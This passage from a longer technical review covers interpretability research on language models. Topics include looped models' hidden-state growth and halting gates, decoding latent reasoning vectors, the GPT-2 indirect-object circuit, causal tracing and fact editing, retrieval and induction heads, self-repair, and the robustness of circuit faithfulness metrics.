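Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, show that even when training corrects the prediction after every loop, it gives no direct signal about the length of the hidden state, which the residual stream carries into the next loop. The longer the state, the less an update of a given size changes its direction. Adding a vector of length 1 at a right angle turns a state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but a state of length 10,000 by only 0.006 degrees.

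One experiment used looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters and no normalisation between loops. In the smaller model, the average length of the hidden state reached about 39,000 after four loops, even though training had corrected every loop. With a penalty on length, it stayed at 17. Without the penalty, the model predicted text no better after four loops (perplexity 5.59) than after one (5.58). With the penalty, perplexity fell from 5.22 after one loop to 5.00 after four.

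Sharma and Vu also rescaled each token's state to the length it had after the first loop. This barely changed the prediction error of the models with normalised outputs, so the growth in length carried little information that these models needed. In the published Ouro 1.4B, which does normalise between loops, multiplying the final state by anything from 0.1 to 10 left the prediction error almost unchanged.

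Whether a state has settled can depend on how researchers measure it. In some of the untrained models that Blayney and colleagues tested, the state's direction seemed to converge while its length grew without limit. Each new layer's contribution was too small to turn such a long vector. A decoding tool that normalises the state would show a steady prediction even as the state kept growing.

### Checking the state separately from the output

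When a looped model gives a wrong answer, the answer may be missing from the state, or the output layer may fail to extract it. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, separated these possibilities in Ouro 2.6B. They removed the normalisation between loops but kept it before the output, then asked the model to evaluate logic circuits with two possible answers. These are the results after four loops:

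| | Ouro as released | Normalisation between loops removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own output | 64.2% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a new linear probe | 67.4% | 55.6% |
| Probe trained on shuffled answers | 55.5% | 51.9% |

Guessing between the two answers would give 50% accuracy, so an accuracy of zero means that the model had stopped producing either one. The probe also did little better than its control, so the altered state no longer contained the answer in a form that a linear probe could find. Checking only the output would not have revealed this second failure.

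When Viakhirev and colleagues removed the normalisation between loops from a finished model, the hidden state's length changed by at most a factor of about two, so runaway growth doesn't explain the damage. They attribute it to the mismatch between how the model was trained and how it was run. This doesn't refute Sharma and Vu, whose models were trained without normalisation between loops.

### An answer that appears suddenly

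In another preprint, *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) reports a looped model in which the answer appears abruptly. Lam-Muir trained the 30-million-parameter model on 2,000 invented facts, with questions that required chaining up to ten of them. The correct answer typically first ranked highest after one loop for one-fact questions and after four loops for ten-fact questions. In the loop where this happened, the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens typically changed by 5.8 to 8.0 logits, compared with 0.2 or less in other loops. The intermediate entities in the chain never ranked highest at the output layer.

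The jump in the gap is more informative than the change in rank, because some loop has to be the first in which the answer ranks top. But Lam-Muir recorded the state only after whole loops, so the answer could have built up gradually across the four layers in each loop.

The missing entities fit what Lu and colleagues found in Huginn, and this model too may store them in a form that the output layer doesn't show. Lam-Muir didn't test this by intervening on the state. The result also comes from one small model on one kind of task, and the only replication reused the original model's random seed. It justifies running similar tests on larger models, but it isn't yet evidence that looped language models generally reach answers this way.

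Lam-Muir also withdrew an earlier claim that the hidden state slows down when the answer appears, because the effect came from changes in the state's length. After the answer appeared, about 96% of the state's movement (measured by squared distance) was a change in length, which had almost no effect on the output.

### Vectors trained to replace written steps

Researchers have had more success decoding Coconut and CODI, two methods that train a model to reason in vectors. These models feed the last layer's output back in as the next token instead of repeating layers. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied versions based on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, each with six reasoning vectors.

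They first tested whether the models needed these vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any of them. Earlier researchers had suggested that Coconut used its vectors to search many paths at once, but its performance on these puzzles didn't depend on them. On maths problems, the models did need at least some of the vectors.

One such problem asks how long someone spends on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the output matrix to Coconut's vectors, they found 30, 40 and then 70. Across the four models, they recovered a complete known solution for 65 to 93% of correctly answered problems and 24 to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. They found solutions to other problems only 2 to 8% of the time, so the method doesn't recover just any solution they look for.

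The 65 to 93% range counts any number from the question as available to the model. If every number in a step must appear in the vectors, not just its result, the figure falls to between 8 and 17% for three of the four models. These three models seem to store mainly the results of steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could confirm a full chain of steps in 67% of correct answers when every step had to pass all three such tests. This shows that the vectors change with the question as a calculation would, but it doesn't show that the model uses the decoded numbers to reach its answer, and they don't claim that it does.

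These results don't hold for Huginn, which wasn't trained the way Coconut and CODI were. Those two models learned from written solutions, with vectors replacing the written steps, and this may be why the steps can be read from the vectors.

### Choosing when to stop

Some looped models include a halting gate, a small function that looks at the state after each loop and gives a probability of stopping there. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, write the chance of stopping at loop t as

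q(t) = g(t) × (1 − g(1)) × … × (1 − g(t−1))

where g(t) is the gate's output at loop t. The last loop receives whatever probability remains. With at most four loops and gate outputs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.09. If the rule is to stop once the total reaches 0.9, the model stops after the third loop.

An early stop does not necessarily mean that the question was easy for the model, because training also uses these probabilities to weight the prediction error of each loop. In this example, the fourth loop's error gets only 9% of the weight, so training does little to make that loop's state useful. A gate can therefore favour an early stop partly because training left the later loops weak.

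Popescu and colleagues separated the two effects with small models that calculate modulo 23 in up to six loops. They trained some with fixed weights for every loop and added a stopping rule afterwards, such as stopping when the model is confident enough in its prediction. These simple rules often matched or beat learned gates. When they froze trained models and fitted new gates, the results suggested that the main problem was the states that joint training had produced, rather than gates too simple to make good choices. Ouro's built-in gate was competitive with the simple rules but not always the best.

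## Switching off and swapping attention heads and MLP blocks: the behaviours explained

Researchers have used ablation and patching more thoroughly on attention heads and MLP blocks than on experts or looped blocks. The best-known results date from 2022 to 2024 and come from models that are small by today's standards, so they are partly of historical interest. Researchers have since revised some of them.

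### Finding the name that appears only once

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule finds it: list the names in the sentence, cross out any that appear twice and output the one that is left.

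The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. On average, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task, probably because the correct name then had to have a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

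To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They took a second prompt from the same template with three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". They then reran the original prompt, replacing one head's output with its value from the second prompt. All other heads kept their original outputs, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLP blocks. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head had been contributing useful information to the output without passing it through other heads.

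Three heads had a large effect of this kind. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that influence where those three attend, and continued in this way back to the early layers. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", copy information about the "John" just before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
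| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also pass on the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", collect this information and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are off |

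The induction heads would normally raise the score of "went", the word that followed "John" last time, but in this circuit their output mainly marks a position.

Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. When they passed names through the OV matrices of the name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where it stands. By patching these heads from specially built sentences, they could reverse either signal, or replace the name signal with one for an unrelated name. The resulting gaps between the two logits were:

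| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula 2.31p + 0.99n comes close to all six values, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and n is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value is −3.16, so the model favours "John" almost as strongly as it favoured "Mary" with the original signals.

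### How much the 26 heads explain

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the 26-head circuit with its average over three-name prompts. The logit gap between the correct and incorrect names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. However, they left all the MLP blocks on, and the model can't do the task with all the MLP blocks after the first switched off. The 26 heads therefore explain how information moves between words, but they aren't sufficient for the task without the MLP blocks.

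A faithful circuit can also leave out a duplicate of itself that the model uses. Wang and colleagues' completeness test checks for this by comparing the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The two had similar gaps when they removed random sets of heads or one whole group. When they searched for the worst set, the gaps differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. The circuit therefore poorly predicts the full model's behaviour when some combinations of heads are missing.

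Their minimality test checks whether each head contributes anything, if necessary with some of the other heads already switched off. Switching off each head changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size, which is a low threshold.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit with about half as many heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers. Its gap was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Judged on faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit was better, but it did much worse when random sets of heads were removed. Much of what it lacks is the backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Such compensation is a problem for ablation in general.

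### From a landmark to its city

Researchers have tied factual recall to MLP blocks as well as attention heads. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied a method they call causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual statements. For example, the model answers "Seattle" when prompted for the city of the Space Needle. They first added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, such as those for "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored activations from the normal run, one place at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back.

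Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When the MLP outputs there were held at their noisy values, restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers had little effect, so that state's information must normally pass through the MLP blocks above it. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values made no such difference.

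Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and that attention heads in later layers copy them to the last token. They also changed individual facts by editing one MLP block. Other researchers could change a fact by editing layers where causal tracing had not located it, which makes successful edits weaker evidence for this conclusion.

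In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information travels from the subject of a question to the answer. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, each on about 1,200 questions it answered correctly. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in a range of middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. It fell by 35 to 45% when they blocked attention to the other words, which state what is being asked about the subject, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives what is being asked before it receives the information about the subject.

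Geva and colleagues then used the logit lens to examine the hidden state at the subject's last token. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were associated with the subject, judged from Wikipedia. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel" and "Stark". Zeroing the outputs of ten early MLP blocks at that token reduced the share of associated tokens by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

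The model still has to select the one association that answers the question. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the last token, decoded on its own, ranked the final answer first for 68.2% of questions, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. The answer's average rank at the subject was about 1,000, so the heads did more than copy a top-ranked answer.

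Both studies find that MLP blocks are important at the subject and attention heads at the last token, but they differ on where the knowledge is stored. Geva and colleagues found that early MLP blocks also contribute. In GPT-2 XL, they found that the weights of at least one head linked the subject to the answer in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted that answer. This suggests that the heads themselves hold some of the facts, although decoding weights with the output matrix only approximates what a head does.

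Newer models may use attention and MLP blocks differently to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than MLP blocks do. Although all these models have both components, training can evidently change how much each contributes to recall.

### Heads that look things up in long texts

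Sometimes the answer is in the prompt and the model only has to find it. Wu, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question about it. They gave each attention head a retrieval score, which is the fraction of tokens in the hidden sentence that the head attends to most strongly while the model generates the same token. A head that does this for 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9.

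They ran about 600 such tests on each model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned versions of a model mostly used the same retrieval heads as the original.

Wu and colleagues then switched off the heads with the highest scores and tested the models on new hidden sentences. With 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, performance fell below 50% in every model, while switching off 50 random heads lowered it much less. The kind of error also changed as more heads were switched off. For a hidden sentence that recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, a model with some of its retrieval heads off might mention the sandwich but omit the park, while a model with all of them off still wrote fluent English but recommended something else entirely.

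The effect also appeared outside this artificial test. In Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, switching off retrieval heads lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. On knowledge and maths questions, switching them off made little difference when the model answered directly but hurt performance considerably when it reasoned in writing first, probably because written reasoning requires the model to look back at the question and its own earlier steps.

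Random heads are an easy baseline to beat, because most heads have little to do with retrieval. The comparison shows that high-scoring heads matter more than average ones, but other heads could still matter. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score counts only literal copying and may miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. The number of retrieval heads also depends on the cut-off score. Wu and colleagues set it at 0.1, and *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) uses 0.5.

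*SEAL* (2025) tests single heads without first choosing them by how often they copy. In LongChat-7B, a 2023 model for long conversations, removing one head could change how accurately the model found a number in a long text by 20% or more, and removing some heads improved accuracy. Some heads therefore seem to interfere with retrieval, which a search for copying would not reveal. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still detects retrieval heads by how often they copy. These newer removal tests use models from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show how much today's leading models rely on a few such heads.

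### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning means using information in the prompt to do better at a task without changing the model's weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. During training, this measure improved suddenly, just as induction heads formed. In small models without MLP blocks, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

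Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and described their evidence for those models as correlational. But in a model with 13 billion parameters, they found induction heads that also did more abstract things. One attended to earlier lines that fitted the same pattern, such as a month followed by an animal, even when the words were different. This made it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but it didn't show how much a large model depends on them.

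Other researchers measure in-context learning by few-shot accuracy. They show a model a few solved examples, such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", and ask it to complete "tall:". The answer, "short", appears nowhere in the prompt, so copying can't produce it. Copying helps much more in ordinary text. An unusual surname in a novel is hard to predict when it first appears, but the model can copy it after that, which lowers the error on later tokens.

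Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in few-shot prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. They replaced one head's output with its average output over prompts with correct examples. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

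Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But the two scores were related. The leading function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads. When Yin and Steinhardt switched off induction heads without allowing for this relationship, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they switched off random heads, as earlier researchers had found.

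They then repeated the ablations but spared the top 2% of heads on the other score:

| Heads switched off | Few-shot accuracy | Advantage of later tokens over earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | about the same effect as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | large drop | smaller effect in these models |

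The earlier claim was partly right about the measure Olsson and colleagues used, but it doesn't extend to few-shot learning in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, which helps explain why studies of small models gave induction heads the main role.

Induction heads may still help models learn to use examples during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time induction heads appeared. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but ablating heads in a fully trained model can't test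 this.

When the answer does appear in the context, induction heads can be essential. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this on artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

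The importance of each kind of head also depends on how a model gets its depth. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models that all apply 36 layers. One was an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters, another applied eight of its layers twice, and the third started shallow and grew during training by duplicating layers. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Switching off induction heads hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads remained important, however. The small role that Yin and Steinhardt found for induction heads in few-shot learning may therefore be specific to ordinary transformers.

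The same comparison shows that a large advantage for later tokens doesn't make a model good at prediction. The looped model improved more between early and late tokens than the ordinary model did, but its predictions were worse throughout. For example, if one model's error falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and another's from 3.4 to 2.7, the second gains more from the context but still has the higher error at both points.

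### What makes these behaviours easier to study

Most of these experiments use short answers that are easy to score, and compare two conditions that differ in one respect:

| Behaviour | Output | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | one name | same template with three names | gap between two logits |
| Recalling a fact | one token | same prompt with noise on the subject, or with attention blocked | probability of the answer |
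| Finding a hidden sentence | a phrase from the prompt | random heads switched off | share of the sentence recovered |
| Following examples | a short answer | same examples with shuffled answers, or random heads switched off | accuracy |

When two prompts line up word for word, researchers can swap an activation at one position and attribute the change in the answer to that swap. Few useful tasks allow such prompts. A request to repair a program has many acceptable answers, each hundreds of tokens long, and changing one word of the request may change the whole answer. Researchers then have no single pair of logits to compare, and the two runs soon stop lining up token by token. The needle test and the comparison of early and late tokens work without matched prompts, but they show only that a set of heads matters, not how information passes from one head to the next.

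Researchers also tend to choose tasks that the model already does well. Geva and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so their three-step account describes successful recall and may not describe what happens when a model answers incorrectly.

Even a small change to a prompt can produce behaviour that a circuit doesn't fully explain. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The model then ranked "John", the wrong answer, above "Mary" in 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% for the original prompts and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues had used the circuit to predict this weakness correctly, although they admit that someone could have found it without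 the circuit. The circuit could not fully explain the result, because the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", and none of the prompts used in the original analysis had a second "Mary".

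## Why the same interventions can mislead

If a researcher switches off an attention head and the model still answers correctly, the head may be irrelevant, or other components may have made up for its loss. In GPT-2 small, the backup name mover heads compensate in this way when the name mover heads are switched off.

### When later components make up for a loss

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score of "Rome", but the score falls by only 0.8 when we remove the head. These invented numbers show how that can happen:

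| Contribution to "Rome" | Intact model | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 |
| A later head | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| A later MLP block | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Total score | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The later head adds 0.8 more than before and the MLP block subtracts 0.4 less, so they restore 1.2 of the missing 2.0, or 60%. Researchers call this self-repair. Both measurements of the ablated head are correct. It adds 2.0 in a normal run, and the model is 0.8 worse off without it. But a ranking based on ablation would put this head below one that adds only 1.0 and whose removal no other component compensates for.

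McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of change in *The Hydra Effect* when they removed whole attention layers from a model recalling facts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. The effect also occurred in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, so dropout alone does not explain it.

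In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models and tested the models on ordinary text. Self-repair was usually partial, varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshot, so we can't correct ablation results by multiplying them by a fixed factor.

Part of the repair comes from rescaling the final vector, which happens even if no other component changes its output. If removing a head makes that vector 10% shorter, everything left in it counts about 11% more. In the example, the other contributions add up to 3.0 in the intact model, and rescaling alone would raise them to 3.3.

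The simplest remedy is to report a head's direct contribution alongside the effect of removing it. Researchers can also hold later components at their original outputs, as in path patching, so that they can't compensate. Removing the backups as well is harder because researchers have to find them first, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

### Finding a fact and changing it

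Meng and colleagues' successful edits seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J and compared each edit's success with how strongly causal tracing had pointed to that layer.

The tracing results were almost no help in choosing where to edit. Edits worked better in some layers than in others, but the layer's number predicted success far better than the tracing results did. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit. For one of these, the tracing results were related to success, but the layer's number was still a much better predictor.

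This can happen because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose a block in layer 15 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle". An edit in layer 6 that adds 5 to the score of "Paris" can change the answer without changing the layer 15 block. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited block can influence the answer, as many blocks can, but not that the model normally gets the answer from that block.

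Causal tracing may still correctly identify which blocks pass on the fact in a normal run, because Hase and colleagues didn't test that. But researchers can't assume that tracing will find the best place to make an edit.

### What replaces the missing parts

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate the components outside it, and they have to choose what to replace them with. In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation could shift faithfulness scores considerably. They concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

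For example, Wang and colleagues tested the name circuit in GPT-2 small by replacing activations outside it with averages over sentences that all end where a name should follow. These averages can still give later layers the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the right one. With zeros, the circuit would also have to establish that a name comes next. A low score with zeros and a high score with averages could both be correct, because they measure how well the circuit does two different tasks.

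The formula can cause trouble too. The usual faithfulness score compares the circuit with the full model on the original prompt and on an altered one:

score = (circuit − full model on altered prompt) / (full model on original prompt − full model on altered prompt)

A score of 1 means that the circuit performs exactly like the full model. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, calculated it for multiple-choice questions about marketing. They measured performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones:

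| Question | Full model | Full model, altered prompt | Circuit | Usual score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

On the first question, the full model slightly favours the wrong options and the circuit favours the right one. The circuit differs from the model by more than the altered prompt does, yet it scores above 2. Averages can hide this problem, since a circuit that scores 2 on one question and 0 on another has a perfect average of 1.

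Wu and Barez propose measuring the distance between the circuit and the model instead. They divide it by the distance between the model's two results, subtract the answer from 1 and replace any negative score with zero. A circuit that does better than the model then gets the same score as one that does worse by the same amount. On simple tasks such as completing a sentence with a name, the usual score typically stays between 0 and 1, so the older results don't necessarily have this fault.

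### The same components for six tasks

A circuit can pass an ablation test for a task even if it has little to do with that task in particular. If a model needs one MLP block for everything, removing the block will ruin its answers to addition problems and history questions alike. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore tests two more properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter from one prompt to the next, and specific if it matters more to its own task than to others.

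The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, completing a sentence with a name, finding an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of science questions, one easier and one harder. The five models were two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, plus Qwen3-4B, and had between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

For each task, Li and Subramani scored every attention head and MLP block on each of 1,000 prompts. The task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons.

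The scores for the parts came from two fast estimates of patching. EAP-IG averages gradients over several points between the original prompt and the altered one. RelP (relevance patching) changes how the gradient passes back through the layers, for instance by treating attention patterns as constants.

Li and Subramani call their measure of consistency reuse. It is the average share of a prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit, so if a list has 23 components and 20 of them are in the circuit, reuse for that prompt is 87%. Lists drawn at random would give practically zero, because no component would appear on half of them. For specificity, they compared the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit with the average loss from removing each of the other five:

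| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across a task's prompts but hardly specific to that task. For example, removing the addition circuit found with EAP-IG typically hurt an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit did. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across a task's prompts.

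The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. If every circuit had 20 components, that would be about 14 shared components between tasks and seven or eight between methods.

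### How much the overlap proves

Some of the overlap between circuits for different tasks follows from arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, counting attention heads and MLP blocks, so a top-10% list contains about 23. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks, and each model has only 26 of those. Any two sets of 23 blocks drawn from the same 26 share at least 20, whatever the tasks are.

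Removing nearly every MLP block probably also leaves little of the model working. If accuracy is close to zero whichever of two circuits is removed, the difference between the two accuracies has to be small. The 0.7-point result might therefore reflect how destructive the ablation was more than how the model divides its work.

Another experiment weakens this objection by using smaller sets. Li and Subramani kept only the components that were listed for every prompt of a task. For each pair of tasks, they separately removed the components shared by both circuits and those found in only one. The shared components mattered most for every task except addition. For most tasks, removing the components exclusive to one circuit hurt other tasks at least about as much as that circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive components destroyed 95% of its accuracy and 25%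 of the accuracy on other tasks.

The results also don't depend much on replacing outputs with zeros. When Li and Subramani used averages instead, the accuracy losses were very similar (a correlation of 0.97), and the extra loss for EAP-IG circuits rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points. So the type of ablation can change a faithfulness score without overturning every conclusion based on ablation.

Alternatively, the circuits may overlap because models do reuse the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest that such general-purpose parts may help models generalise and deserve study in their own right.

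*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's name circuit also belonged to its circuit for a task about coloured objects. The two tasks may share an algorithm, but researchers have to check the overlap between unrelated tasks before concluding this, because addition and science questions also share most of their components under EAP-IG.

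The top 10% of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B comprises about 23,000 neurons, of which about 900 (3.9%) were reused. Most neurons on such a long list may have little effect, which would lower reuse. However, reuse remained far below the level for whole components at every circuit size Li and Subramani tried, down to the top 1%. Removing the few recurring neurons still usually caused a large loss of accuracy.

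Completing a sentence with a name was an exception, because removing that task's neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy. The task depends on attention heads to move names between positions. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits contain no attention heads, so their analysis probably left out the parts that matter most.

The experiments didn't include models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that require long answers. Larger models may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. The results are still a reason for caution when editing a whole weight matrix to change one fact, because the edit may also affect unrelated tasks that use the same matrix.

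### Directions inside a head

Perhaps whole components are the wrong unit, and a head that seems to serve every task has a separate part for each. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divide heads and MLP blocks into directions. They use singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple operations. For what a head copies, this gives

OV x = Σ σₖ (rₖ · x) wₖ

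Each term measures how much of the direction rₖ the input contains, multiplies that amount by a strength σₖ and adds the resulting amount of the direction wₖ to the output. Suppose a head has two terms with strengths 5 and 2, and its input contains 1 unit of the first input direction and 3 units of the second. Its output then contains 5 units of the first output direction and 6 of the second. Either component could matter to a task on its own, but an ordinary ablation of the head would remove both.

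Ahmad and colleagues give every term a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep. They train these numbers to be as small as possible while keeping the model's predictions the same. In the OV matrices and MLP blocks, they replace whatever they remove with the corresponding part from an altered prompt, so later layers still receive fairly normal inputs.

They report that only a few directions in the name movers matter for choosing the name, and that a single name mover contains several overlapping functions. On a task about pronouns, some directions pushed the prediction towards "he" or "she", and the researchers could control the answer by changing the strength of these directions. This is better evidence than the decomposition alone, because even a random matrix can be decomposed into directions.

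The mathematics also requires the directions to be at right angles to one another, but a model's functions may not be. When two strengths are equal, the choice of directions isn't unique. A direction could also serve many tasks, as whole components do, so these smaller units still need to be tested for specificity.

Sparse autoencoder features don't have to be at right angles. Li and Subramani repeated their tests with these features in Gemma 2 2B, the only model for which they used ready-made autoencoders. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than removing another task's circuit, by an average of 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits on five of the six tasks, and still far less consistent than circuits of whole components.

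### A circuit for one prompt
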